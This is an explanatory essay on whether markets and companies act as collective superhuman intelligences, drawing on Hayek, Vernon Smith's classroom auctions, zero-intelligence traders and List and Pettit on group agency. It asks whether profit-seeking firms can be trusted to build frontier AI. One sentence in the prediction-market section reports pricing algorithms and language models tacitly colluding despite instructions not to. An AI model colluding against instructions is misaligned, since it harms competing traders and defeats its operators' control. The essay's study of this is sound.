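# Markets and corporate capital as collective intelligence, and whether they can be trusted with transformative AI

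## The claim that markets and companies are already superhuman minds

Economists have observed since the eighteenth century that markets produce results nobody planned. From about 2010, several people, including a statistician, a computer scientist and two science fiction writers, built on this observation. They argued that markets and corporations are already something like artificial intelligences, because humans made them, they accomplish more than any single human could, and no human fully controls them. Most of them also worried that such systems pursue profit, which is not the same as human good. That worry has become more practical now that companies competing for profit build the most capable AI. Whether a society can safely leave that work to them depends in part on how much of the comparison is true, and the comparison relies on a few words that people use loosely.

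### Markets, prices, companies and capital

A market is a set of buyers and sellers whose trades set prices, with no one in charge of the outcome. Someone may run the stock exchange or own the hall where farmers sell vegetables, and a government usually enforces the contracts, but none of them decides how many carrots the town eats or what the carrots cost.

Prices change as people trade. For example, if customers want to rent more AI chips than the owners have to offer, the owners can raise the hourly rent. Some customers then use fewer chips or drop projects they cared about only mildly, while chipmakers have a reason to build more, all without anyone ordering these changes. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) based his case for markets on adjustments like these.

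A corporation, or company, is a legal entity that owns property, makes contracts and acts through its members. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, adds that it can sue and be sued, and that the state can prosecute and punish it. The entity persists as its members come and go, which Stewart Kyd, who wrote the first English treatise on corporate law in the 1790s, called "perpetual succession under an artificial form". The novelist Charles Stross (2018), in *Dude, you broke the future!*, quotes Kyd's definition and also singles out 1844, when a British statute set up a register on which anyone could enter a new company for a fee. Later laws limited how much shareholders, the people who own portions of a company, could lose if it failed.

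Kuipers places for-profit companies in a broader category that also includes charities, unions, churches and governments. The claims about superhuman minds are mostly about for-profit companies, whose shareholders expect a profit.

The comparison with AI tends to blur a difference between companies and markets. Managers give instructions inside a company, and an employee who ignores them may lose the job, but nobody gives instructions to the companies in a market. Writers often move from "the corporation" to "the market" to "capitalism" within a page, as if whatever was true of one was true of the others. Microsoft has a board of directors and a budget, while the world wheat market has neither, so even if Microsoft has goals, the wheat market may not.

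Capital is wealth used to produce more wealth. A hundred million dollars spent on a data centre is capital if the owner rents out the computers inside, whereas the same sum spent on a yacht is consumption. Investors supply capital mainly by lending money in return for interest, or by buying shares in return for a portion of the company's earnings. They can also refuse to supply more, which gives them an influence over a company's plans that few of its employees have. Some authors also use "capital" to mean the whole self-expanding system of such wealth, as when they write that capital "wants" to grow. That usage assumes that the system has a direction of its own, which may be true but needs a separate argument.

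### Intelligence, alignment and the other borrowed terms

Much of the dispute arises because intelligence has no agreed definition. A common working definition is the ability to solve problems and reach goals. Kuipers started from a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A company easily meets this definition, with sales figures as sensors and staff and machines as actuators. A thermostat also meets it, so meeting it doesn't prove much by itself. Kuipers also required goals, plans, stored knowledge and inference, and a large company plausibly meets this fuller list, though a thermostat does not.

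Collective intelligence is the ability of a group or institution to solve problems, as distinct from the abilities of its individual members. An aircraft maker can design an airliner, for example, though none of its engineers could design a whole one alone. Superintelligence is a much more demanding standard, which a system meets only if it far outperforms the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. A pocket calculator is superhuman at long division but isn't superintelligent, because it can do almost nothing else. Since the word "superhuman" covers both the calculator and a superintelligence, it is easy to show that something is superhuman at some tasks and then proceed as if one had shown it to be superintelligent.

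Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what the people it serves or affects want. AI researchers mostly use the term for the problem of getting a machine to pursue what its makers or users intend. The term also applies fairly well to institutions, as long as it is clear each time whose wants are meant. A tobacco company that raises its dividend every year may be very well aligned with its shareholders while its customers die early. The most important standard for trust is public welfare, meaning how well life goes for everyone affected, not only owners and customers.

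The usual defence of markets treats profit as a tolerable proxy for that welfare, a measurable stand-in for it, as a test score is for good schoolwork. On this view, a company profits by selling people things they value at more than the things cost to make, so high profits are a sign that it has benefited people. One familiar reason the proxy can fail is the externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is left out of its price, such as the harm from factory smoke. If a customer pays for an AI chatbot and uses it to defraud a stranger, the subscription price reflects what the service is worth to the customer and what it costs the company to run, but it leaves out the stranger's loss unless a court or regulator adds it.

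Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This defines it by its effects rather than its internal workings, so a machine could qualify without being superintelligent if enough firms handed it enough of their work.

### The argument in four premises

Few of the writers set the argument out step by step, and they do not all make every part of it. Put together from their various versions, it has four premises:

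1. Markets and corporations solve problems that no individual can solve.
2. So they are superhuman intelligences.
3. What they pursue differs from public welfare.
4. They finance and direct the development of advanced AI.

Almost everyone accepts premise 1 for at least some problems, such as supplying a large city with food. Premise 2 is a larger inference than its "so" suggests. It requires a definition of intelligence broad enough to include markets, and a sense of "superhuman" stronger than the one that applies to the calculator. A market that allocates tin better than any planner may still be unable to write a proof or detect that it is causing a famine.

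Premise 3 contains two claims. The first is that these systems pursue anything at all, which is easier to believe of a company with a strategy than of a market without one. The second is that what they pursue diverges from public welfare. Any proxy diverges from its goal somewhere, so the useful question is how far and under what conditions. The funding in premise 4 is a matter of record, but "direct" is less certain, because engineers, founders and governments also influence what the companies build.

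Each premise needs its own test, because some could be true even if others are false. A company can poison a river without being a mind, and if premise 2 turned out to be false, premises 3 and 4 would still give outsiders a reason to ask who checks the companies' work. Premise 2 adds that these outsiders may be less capable than the companies they are trying to check.

People who accept most of the four premises reach contradictory conclusions. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, took the likeness to mean that executives who fear a ruthless machine are unwittingly describing their own kind of capitalism. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepted the likeness but objected that it gives no reason to think the machine would be harmless. Others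 note that humanity has survived centuries of living with markets, and infer that a system can be powerful, fast-growing and hard to align without being a mortal danger. A follower of Hayek might start from premise 1 and conclude that governments should leave AI alone, because no regulator has as much knowledge as the market uses. Kuipers drew a milder lesson, that humans and corporations have to work out rights and responsibilities for living together. Such different conclusions suggest that the premises are too vague, or that each writer is relying on a further, unstated premise.

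### Where the idea came from

The best-known sentence in Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) describes an investor who seeks only his own gain but is led, as if by an invisible hand, to serve "an end which was no part of his intention". Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith on the natural ordering Tendency of Free Markets* reprints it under a title that suggests a general law, but Smith was explaining only why merchants who want their money safe tend to invest it at home, to their country's benefit. The broader reading, in which free competition turns self-interest into the good of all, owes much to twentieth-century economists. Paul Samuelson popularized it in his 1948 textbook, though he also complained there of the harm it had done. Hayek had moved the question from motives to knowledge in his article in the *American Economic Review* for September 1945, where he argued that prices let people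 act on facts that no one of them possesses. He compared the price system to machinery and telecommunications, not to a mind, and his point was that an economy could do without a single mind that knew everything.

The comparison with AI came 65 years later. On 28 November 2010 the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, proposed that the Singularity, the predicted moment when runaway technology leaves human understanding behind, had already happened by 1918. Shalizi described markets and bureaucracies as its inhuman information-processing systems, but thought them "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". Within a fortnight Stross published a post describing the corporation as a "hive organism" with priorities unlike a human's, and Frase (2010) responded the same day in *Marx's Theory of Alien Nation*. Kuipers made the case in the terms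 of AI research in April 2012. *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, a short essay from 2013, asked whether pursuing profit had long been close to, but not the same as, improving human life. Chiang's essay appeared on BuzzFeed in December 2017. Later that month Stross told a hackers' congress in Leipzig that corporations are "very old, very slow AIs", and Boing Boing (2017) promptly linked the two. Stross posted the text of the talk in January 2018, so it is sometimes dated 2017 and sometimes 2018.

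### Who builds frontier AI in late 2026

Private companies build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet, with Meta, Microsoft and xAI (now part of SpaceX) also competing. They pay for this work with earnings from older businesses and, increasingly, with outside money. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expect to spend up to $828 billion in 2026 on capital expenditure (long-lived assets such as data centres and chips), according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Amazon accounts for $220 billion of this, Alphabet for up to $205 billion, Microsoft for about $170 billion, Meta for up to $145 billion and SpaceX for up to $88 billion. Not all of this spending is on AI, but AI explains its growth. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under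 scrutiny*, puts the total for the first four companies alone at over $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. In the third quarter, all five companies except Microsoft spent more on such assets than their operations brought in, and some are looking to borrow or raise more. On 30 October, partly in response to the spending, companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in market value in a day. Less than three weeks later, investors bought a record $81.3 billion of shares in Anthropic's first public offering, passing the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The bank Goldman Sachs expects more than $7 trillion of spending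 on AI over five years. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites this forecast and comments that the leading labs will have to earn a profit on the spending, and so will have to outpace their competitors.

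## How prices solve problems that no one person could

The first premise, that markets solve problems no individual can, owes most to Hayek, who began by asking what problem an economy faces. If one person knew every resource, production method and preference, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of logic, though the calculation would be very long. But nobody knows all this. A shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and a foreman knows which machine stood idle this morning. Such facts go out of date quickly, and most are lost when a statistician adds them up.

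Hayek used tin as an example. Suppose a mine closes somewhere, or somebody finds a new use for the metal. The few people who know about it buy more tin or sell less, and the price rises. A canning company that knows about neither sees only that tin now costs more. It may use thinner plating or switch to glass, and the glassmakers then need more of their own materials. The canner has to know its own business, including what a switch to glass would cost. It learns from the price how scarce tin has become compared with other things it could buy. It doesn't need to know the cause, who else wants the tin, or what they want it for. Hayek called it a "marvel" that tens of thousands of people would use less of a material when nobody had ordered them to and perhaps only a handful knew why.

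The example makes prices look slightly better than they are, because the cause of a shortage sometimes matters. A canner deciding whether to rebuild its factory for glass would want to know whether the mine will reopen next month. The price of tin for delivery next year may help, but only if people trade on what they know about the mine. Hayek himself thought the adjustments were probably never perfect and worked less well as prices became more rigid. The tin also goes to whoever will pay the most for it, who may not be the buyer who would benefit most.

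### An auction with eight traders

A small example lets us measure what a market achieves. In a double auction, buyers call out bids and sellers call out asking prices, and a trade happens whenever someone accepts an offer. Stock exchanges run electronic versions. Suppose four people each want a second-hand bicycle and four others each have one to sell. Each buyer knows the most she would pay, and each seller knows the least he would accept, but nobody knows anyone else's limit.

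| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's value | $100 | $80 | $60 | $30 |
| Seller's cost | $20 | $40 | $50 | $90 |

Each trade creates a gain equal to the buyer's value for the bicycle minus the seller's, and the price only divides that gain between them. The first three buyers value the bicycles at $240 in total, and the first three sellers value them at $110, so trades among these six people create a gain of $130. A fourth trade would move a bicycle from someone who values it at $90 to someone who values it at $30, which would lower the total gain by $60. The largest possible gain is therefore $130.

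Any single price between $50 and $60 produces exactly these trades. At $55, three buyers want a bicycle and three sellers will sell one. The buyers gain $45, $25 and $5, and the sellers gain $35, $15 and $5, for a total of $130. A planner would have needed all eight numbers to find these trades, but each trader needed only their own number and the price.

The traders could easily do worse. If the $100 buyer meets the $90 seller, they can both profit by trading at $95. The $80 buyer can then buy from the $50 seller, the $60 buyer from the $40 seller, and the $30 buyer from the $20 seller. Everyone trades voluntarily and gains, and four bicycles change hands instead of three, but the total gain is only $70, or 54% of what was available. A double auction makes this outcome less likely because the offers are public. The $100 buyer won't pay $95 if she can hear another seller asking for $60.

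### Classroom markets

In the 1940s the economist Edward Chamberlin had students walk around a room and haggle in pairs, much as in the bad version of the bicycle market. Gjerstad and Shachat report in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that prices were volatile and the students captured only a fraction of the possible gains. From 1955 Vernon Smith ran a similar exercise with different rules, and he reported ten such tests in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962). Each student received a card with a private value or cost. Buyers and sellers then raised their hands and shouted offers to the whole room. After five to ten minutes, a new trading period began with the same cards.

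In the first test, eleven buyers and eleven sellers held cards with prices from $0.75 to $3.25. Theory predicted six trades at $2.00, where supply and demand crossed. None of the students knew this, but their average price was $1.80 in the first period, $1.86 in the second and about $2.03 in each of the last three. The typical gap between a trade's price and the predicted price shrank from 11.8% of the predicted price to 3.5%. Prices moved strongly towards the prediction in eight of the ten tests. Later classes have repeated the result many times. *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade* analysed about 20,000 observations from 2,000 classroom experiments and found that double auctions gave highly reproducible results, close to what theory predicts.

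Smith's two failures are at least as informative. In one, every seller had the same cost, $3.10, so the predicted price was $3.10, with no profit for any seller. The sellers held out, and the price stayed about 20 cents too high, even after Smith reduced demand. When he later ran the same design with real money, including about five cents for each trade, every trade was at $3.10 by the third period. In the other failure, only sellers could make offers, as in a shop. Several buyers overpaid in the first period, saw prices fall afterwards, and then refused to pay much for the rest of the test. Prices stayed below the prediction until Smith let the buyers make offers too.

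Even in the market that had settled fastest, prices rose above the new equilibrium when Smith raised demand, and two sellers whose costs should have priced them out managed to sell. He concluded cautiously that even a small market tends towards equilibrium, as long as someone can prevent collusion and keep all bids, offers and trades public.

### Traders who bid at random

Economists generally attributed such results to traders trying to make as much money as they could. Shyam Sunder came to doubt this almost by accident. After the stock market crash of 1987, which many people blamed on computerised trading, he began teaching a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. In *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, Sunder (2022) recalls that his students first traded by keyboard in a market of six buyers and six sellers, where theory predicted a price of $82 to $86, and then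 wrote programs to trade for them. The students wanted to compete against a program of his, so he and Dhananjay Gode wrote one with a single line of code. As a seller, the program asked for a random amount between its cost and $200, and as a buyer, it bid a random amount between zero and its value. It had no memory and did not learn or try to maximise anything.

Twelve copies of this program captured about 99% of the possible gains, nearly the same as the students. Gode and Sunder assumed their software was faulty and spent months checking it. They found many bugs, but none that changed the result. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), they concluded that Adam Smith's invisible hand can produce "aggregate rationality" even from individual irrationality.

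A simplified case helps explain how random bids can produce a sensible outcome. Suppose a seller has one item that costs nothing to supply. One buyer values it at $1, and a very large crowd of others value it at 50 cents each. Each buyer bids a random amount up to their own value, and the highest bid wins. With so many bidders, someone in the crowd will bid almost exactly 50 cents. The $1 buyer beats that bid half the time. When she loses, the item goes to someone who values it at 50 cents less than she does, so 50 cents of the possible gain is lost. The expected loss is therefore 25 cents, which leaves 75% of the possible gain.

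A crowd that valued the item at any other amount would waste less on average. If its members valued the item at 90 cents, they would win nine times in ten, but each mistake would waste only 10 cents. If they valued it at 10 cents, each mistake would waste 90 cents but would happen only one time in ten. The expected waste is 9 cents in both cases. The rule that the highest bid wins is mainly what limits the waste. Had the seller drawn a name from a hat, the $1 buyer would almost never have won, and with a crowd that put hardly any value on the item, nearly all the gain could have been lost. Sunder calculates that letting both sides make offers raises the guaranteed minimum from 75% to 81%, given repeated rounds of bidding.

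Two groups of critics thought that Gode and Sunder had claimed too much. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that the average price among random traders can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not symmetrical, and that probability theory predicts how far. They then gave the traders a simple form of machine learning, and these "zero-intelligence-plus" traders traded much more like people. Gjerstad and Shachat denied that random traders' prices converge at all. In their comparison, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 for random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for a simple model in which traders learn which offers others accept.

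Their other objection, which goes further, is that a market can't stop traders from accepting losses. Random traders perform well only if they never accept a loss, a restriction Gode and Sunder had treated as part of the market's discipline. But an exchange can at most stop a buyer from bidding money she doesn't have. It has no information about what the goods are worth to her, so it can't stop her from paying more than that. When Gode and Sunder let the programs trade at a loss, the good results disappeared. Traders therefore have to supply a small amount of judgement themselves, by refusing bad deals.

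So the intelligence is partly in the rules and partly in the traders, in proportions that depend on the task. Sensible rules and a refusal to lose money do much to get goods to the right people, but a stable price seems to require some learning. The experiments also leave out much of the thinking that real traders do, because the experimenter prints each person's value on a card. A canner has to work out what tin is worth to it, which may take engineers and market research. Sunder concludes that "a certain kind of intelligence", the extraction of gains from trade, appears to be embedded in market rules. That supports the first premise, but the second premise needs a much more general ability.

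It is less clear whether a market also learns. The essay *A market is a neural network* compares payments to backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a neural network by passing information about its errors backwards through its layers. Consumers pay more for what they want, and the money passes back from firm to firm until it reaches the suppliers of raw materials. One reader objected that a trained network can give good answers to new inputs straight away, while a market has to wait for feedback. The author replied that markets adjust fairly quickly to new conditions, but conceded that they never stop training. Pricing a completely new product usually takes some trial and error, which supports the objection.

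### Pooling scattered information

A buyer in Smith's experiments knew exactly what she would gain from a purchase. Pricing a share is harder, because its value depends on facts that matter to every trader but that each knows only in part. Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder tested this in 1988. In their experiment, an asset's dividend depended on which of three states, X, Y or Z, had occurred. If it was X, they told half the traders "not Y" and the other half "not Z". No trader could be sure of the state alone, but any two with different clues could have worked it out together.

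When the asset paid every trader the same dividend, prices moved close to what they would have been if everyone had known the state. This did not happen when dividends differed between traders, because a trader couldn't tell whether a high price meant that other people knew something or only that the asset paid them more. Pooling also worked when Plott and Sunder offered a separate security for each state. Someone who knew "not Y" could sell the Y security, and others could learn from the fall in its price. These successes may be fragile, since Brice Corgnet and colleagues directly repeated the experiment in a 2023 paper and did not find the same strong evidence that markets pool information.

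The most famous case outside the laboratory is the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. Michael Maloney and Harold Mulherin studied the shares of the four main companies that had built and supplied the shuttle. All four fell within minutes, but by the end of the day three had recovered to losses of around 3%, while Morton Thiokol was down about 12%. Thiokol had made the booster rockets, and more than four months later a presidential commission blamed the disaster on a failed seal in one of them. Maloney and Mulherin looked for insider selling of Thiokol shares and found no clear evidence of it.

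This is impressive, but it is only one case, and a random guess among the four companies would have picked Thiokol one time in four. The market may also have been pricing how much each company stood to lose if the shuttles stopped flying, rather than who was at fault. People tell the story because the market was right, and a fair test would also include the accidents after which the wrong company's shares fell most.

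### When prices don't settle

The bicycle market involved one good. In a whole economy, the price of each good affects the demand for others, so adjusting one price can unbalance the markets for other goods. Economists have often imagined an auctioneer who announces a list of prices, raises those of goods in short supply, lowers those of goods in surplus, and allows trade only once supply matches demand for every good. In 1960 Herbert Scarf showed that this procedure can go on forever, even if everybody honestly takes the announced prices as given.

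Scarf's example needs only three people and three goods. Ann owns one unit of bread and wants bread and cheese in equal amounts. Bob owns one unit of cheese and wants equal amounts of cheese and wine, and Carol owns one unit of wine and wants equal amounts of wine and bread. If all three prices are the same, everyone sells half of what they own and the markets balance. If wine instead costs $2 a unit and the others cost $1, Bob can afford a third of a unit of wine and Carol, who is now richer, keeps two thirds. Demand for wine then equals supply, so the auctioneer leaves its price alone even though it is too high. But people want 7/6 of a unit of bread and only 5/6 of a unit of cheese, so the auctioneer raises the price of bread and lowers the price of cheese. If the auctioneer keeps adjusting prices this way, they circle around the ones that would balance the markets without reaching them.

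Real markets have no such auctioneer, but the problem isn't entirely artificial. In 2004, Christopher Anderson, Charles Plott and colleagues set up versions of Scarf's economy with human traders in double auctions, and prices tended to circle in the direction the theory predicted.

Computer scientists have found a related difficulty. Under standard assumptions, there is always a set of prices that balances every market, but for some kinds of preferences, including fixed proportions like Ann's, finding it is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that are guaranteed to have a solution but may be very slow to solve. PPAD-hard means that a fast general method for finding such prices would also solve every other problem in the class quickly, and researchers have long doubted that such a method exists. The computer scientist Kamal Jain concluded that if a laptop can't find the equilibrium, the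 market can't either. The hardness result applies to the worst cases, and fast methods are known for some simpler preferences. Still, it counts against any claim that markets routinely compute something that machines can't. Markets probably find rough answers to easier problems, as computers also do.

Markets for things that people can resell are also prone to bubbles. In 1988 Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams let people trade an asset that paid dividends for 15 periods and was then worthless. In one design the dividend averaged 24 cents a period, so a share was worth $3.60 at the start and 24 cents less after each period. The traders had enough information to work this out, but prices often rose far above that value and then crashed near the end. People were apparently buying in the hope of reselling at a higher price. The bubbles shrank once the same group had repeated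 the experiment a couple of times, but few investors go through the same boom repeatedly.

### Whether a planner could do it instead

Hayek's article contributed to a debate about socialism. In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises had argued that if the state owned all factories and machines, nobody would trade them, so they would have no prices, and planners couldn't tell whether one way of making something was more wasteful than another. The Polish economist Oskar Lange credited Mises with pointing out the problem, but replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself. It would tell managers to treat those prices as given, then raise the price of anything that ran short and lower the price of anything that piled up.

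Lange's board would in effect do the imaginary auctioneer's job, so Scarf's example is a problem for his proposal too. Hayek had a different objection. According to an Econlib account of the debate, Mises had also stressed that people under socialism lacked incentives, and Hayek added that planners would lack the necessary information even if incentives were no problem. Hayek argued that no set of reports could replace what the man on the spot knows. In the 1960s, Lange thought computers had settled the debate in his favour, because they could solve his equations in under a second.

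Cosma Shalizi, the statistician who placed the Singularity in the past, tested that kind of confidence in a 2012 essay, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*. Soviet planners dealt with about 12 million different goods. Shalizi generously supposed that a computer could plan for 12,000 goods in one second. With the methods he considered, the work grows roughly as the number of goods to the power 3.5, so planning for a thousand times as many would take about 30 billion seconds, or a thousand years. A computer a million times faster would need about nine hours, so this obstacle may not be permanent. But Shalizi also raised two problems that faster computers don't do much to solve. Planners need honest data from managers who may have reasons to lie, and somebody has to decide what the plan should maximise.

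Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI weakens Hayek's case for decentralised decisions in two ways. It can turn local, unwritten know-how into data that someone else can use, and it lets a central decision-maker process far more data. If a machine can record what an experienced foreman knows, there is less reason to leave decisions to the foreman. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this to favour larger and more centralised companies, which is a more immediate prospect than central planning by government. Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, asks whether language models could also transmit knowledge between people more fully than prices do. Farrell regards a price as a summary that loses most of the detail. A model could in principle tell the canner that the mine had flooded and would reopen in March.

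Early evidence suggests that getting knowledge out of people's heads is still difficult. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment, Project Swap, in which AI agents traded books on behalf of 201 people. Measured by the participants' own rankings of the books, the trades scored 0.55, when 0.89 was attainable. About 85% of the shortfall arose because the agents didn't know precisely what the participants wanted. Better agents will presumably narrow this gap, but they won't remove people's reasons for hiding what they know, and some preferences may not exist until a person faces the choice. AI can also strengthen decentralised decision-making, since a small shop with a good model can make better use of its own knowledge. Hayek's claim that central planners could never have the necessary information now looks too strong, but his case for leaving many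 decisions to the people closest to the facts has survived so far.

### Prediction markets and machine forecasters

Prediction markets deliberately apply Hayek's idea to forecasting. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents suggests that traders put the chance at about 70%. Anyone who knows better can profit by trading, and their trades move the price. The forecasts are easy to check because each question eventually has an answer.

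AI systems have been catching up with human forecasters for some time. In a three-month tournament that Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues reported in 2024, the combined forecasts of 12 language models were statistically indistinguishable from those of a crowd of 925 people. The average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate than either alone. The models were far weaker than those of late 2026, so the result probably understates what machines can do now. But the crowd wasn't trading with its own money, so the comparison doesn't directly show that models can beat a market.

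Even if a model did beat the market, the market might still be needed. If the model reads market prices before it answers, part of its accuracy comes from the market. A market also pays people to find things out, while an average of forecasts only combines the information forecasters already have. If they all consult the same model, there may not be much to combine. Paying for information matters most when it is expensive to get and people have reasons to keep it to themselves. Chen and colleagues accept that an average may do as well at lower cost where cooperative forecasters can supply their judgements cheaply. They also note that only the most prominent questions attract much trading. AI traders could increase trading on the others.

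Chen and colleagues propose letting learning agents run parts of the market. In a "HyperMarket", AI systems might stand ready to buy and sell, gather evidence, help decide which bets have won, or adapt the rules of trading. The designers would tune these functions together to make prices as informative as possible. Chen and colleagues tried this in a simulation with contracts on whether various datasets would be released within 12 days. They scored the market as a whole, rewarding accurate prices and deducting points for bets settled wrongly. Joint tuning raised the score from 2.62 to 4.69, a gain of 79%, and did better in 37 of 40 simulated worlds.

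Nearly all of the gain came from one rule, under which the market collected orders and filled them together at a single price. Under continuous trading, fast agents could act on news before slower traders could. Collecting orders took the slow traders from an average loss of 3.4 to an average profit of 9.2. The traders in these 40 worlds were simple programs. In six further worlds, Anthropic's Claude models read the news and supplied the forecasts on which the programs traded. Collecting orders still raised the overall score there, but it left the slow traders slightly worse off.

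Smith's warning about collusion also applies to markets full of machines. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, and others in which language models tacitly colluded despite instructions not to. Their design would forbid an operator from both trading and deciding which bets have won, since the operator could profit by declaring the wrong result.

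## Whether a market, a company or capital has aims of its own

A well-designed auction can find the best trades among a group of strangers even though none of them intends that result. The auction solves a problem, but it may not want anything. The third premise requires that markets and companies want things.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List defines an agent in a way that can apply to people, animals, robots and organisations. An agent has beliefs, which represent how things are, and goals, which represent how it would like things to be. It can act on its surroundings to pursue its goals based on its beliefs. In List's example, someone who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. The definition doesn't require consciousness or much cleverness.

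Nobody can directly observe whether a company has beliefs, so the definition needs an indirect test. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a thing as an agent and seeing whether this helps to predict what it does. The method works well for people and dogs but badly for volcanoes, which physics explains better. Dennett holds that anything that passes this test is an agent, while List treats passing only as good evidence that the thing has beliefs and goals.

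### Companies as group agents

List argues that the statement "Microsoft intends to raise its profits" is more than shorthand for what its managers and shareholders intend. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents. If they can't explain a firm's behaviour without attributing beliefs and goals to it, they have a provisional reason to think it has them, much as physicists believe in electromagnetic fields because they can't otherwise explain certain phenomena. List adds that a profit-maximising firm may fit the textbook picture of a self-interested agent better than any human does.

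This argument doesn't cover every group. Attributing a collective aim to the pedestrians on a street explains nothing about them. List also excludes workers on strike, who act together and may share an intention, because their individual aims explain what happens. Unlike the strikers, who may lack them, a company has procedures for turning its members' views into a single position and keeping it when the members change, even if they disagree bitterly.

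List developed this account with the philosopher Philip Pettit in their book *Group Agency*. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List summarises the book as saying that group agency has "individualistic" foundations, and that everything a company does depends on what people in it do. The difficulty is to explain how a company's position can still differ from those of its members.

### How a board can decide what no director believes

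Suppose an AI company has three directors, Dana, Eli and Fay, and a policy of releasing a new model only if it is both safe and profitable. Each director forms an opinion on the two conditions and then applies the policy to judge whether the model should be released.

| | Is it safe? | Is it profitable? | Should we release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eli | Yes | No | No |
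| Fay | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board's majority positions are inconsistent even though each director's views are consistent. Company policy is to release any model that is safe and profitable, yet the board votes two to one that the model is safe, two to one that it is profitable, and two to one against releasing it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) presents it as a general form of a paradox that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges.

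The board can avoid this inconsistency in two ways. If it votes only on the release, the model stays unreleased and the board has no agreed reason for its decision. If it votes only on the two conditions and applies the policy to the results, the company releases a model that two of its three directors think it should hold back.

A company can even make a decision that no director agrees with. If there is a third condition, that the release is legal, and each director doubts a different one of the three, every condition passes by two votes to one and the company releases the model. The release follows from the directors' opinions and the voting procedure together.

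A company could avoid the problem by never giving reasons, but Pettit argues that any group that declares purposes will face it. A board may decide a question about safety in January and one about profit in March. By June it has to act on both decisions, or explain to staff and investors why it has abandoned one. Pettit thinks such groups must therefore impose consistency on the group as a whole, and that this makes them agents in their own right. List and Pettit also proved that, under fairly general conditions, no voting rule can avoid the problem if it bases the group's view on each question only on the members' views on that question. One exception is a rule that lets a single member decide everything, but then the group has no view apart from that person's.

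Critics reply that directors can anticipate how the procedure will work and vote strategically. Eli thinks the model is safe but opposes the release because he expects it to lose money. If he knows that the board will vote on the conditions, he can vote that the model is unsafe. Fay, who does think it is unsafe, votes the same way, so the safety condition fails and the release is blocked. The company's official judgement is now that the model is unsafe, which two of its three directors don't believe. On this view, the directors are using the procedure for their own ends and remain the only real agents.

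The objection shows that a voting procedure alone can't give a company a mind of its own, but it is weaker against the argument from explanation. Once the minutes record that the model is unsafe, engineers will start fixing it and lawyers will warn customers, whatever Eli privately thinks. An outsider who wants to predict the company's next step will usually do better by knowing its official position than by guessing at his motives. List calls talk of what the company believes "indispensable". That may be too strong, since a complete account of every individual could perhaps replace such talk, but nobody ever has that account.

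The dispute also affects whom to blame. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company's safety procedures were terrible, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. In such cases, List and Pettit would hold the company itself responsible, through its assets or its licence to operate, in addition to any guilty managers. That proposal makes more sense if the company is an agent, unlike a crowd of pedestrians, which it would be odd to punish.

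### Apple without Steve Jobs

Kuipers reached a similar conclusion from AI research, where an intelligent agent needs stored knowledge and inference as well as sensors and actuators. Some of a company's knowledge is in databases and reports, but most is in its staff's heads and skills, including their sense of how people do things there. The company reasons partly through fixed business processes and partly through proposals by individuals, which colleagues check against the company's goals before anyone acts.

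Kuipers argues that a large company is a different agent from even its most powerful member. Apple fired its co-founder Steve Jobs in 1985, which would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. Kuipers accepts that the firing can also be described as a few senior managers winning a power struggle, but he thinks the two descriptions are compatible. When someone chooses between two actions, groups of neurons compete until one wins, and we still say that the person made the choice.

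The example shows that Apple was distinct from Jobs, but not that it was an agent, because an angry crowd can also throw out its leader without having beliefs or plans. The evidence that Apple is an agent has to come from the rest of Kuipers's description, especially that Apple stores knowledge and checks decisions against its goals. Kuipers says, though, that a tiny company is in effect the same agent as its owner, and a big one can be close to that if its founder holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta.

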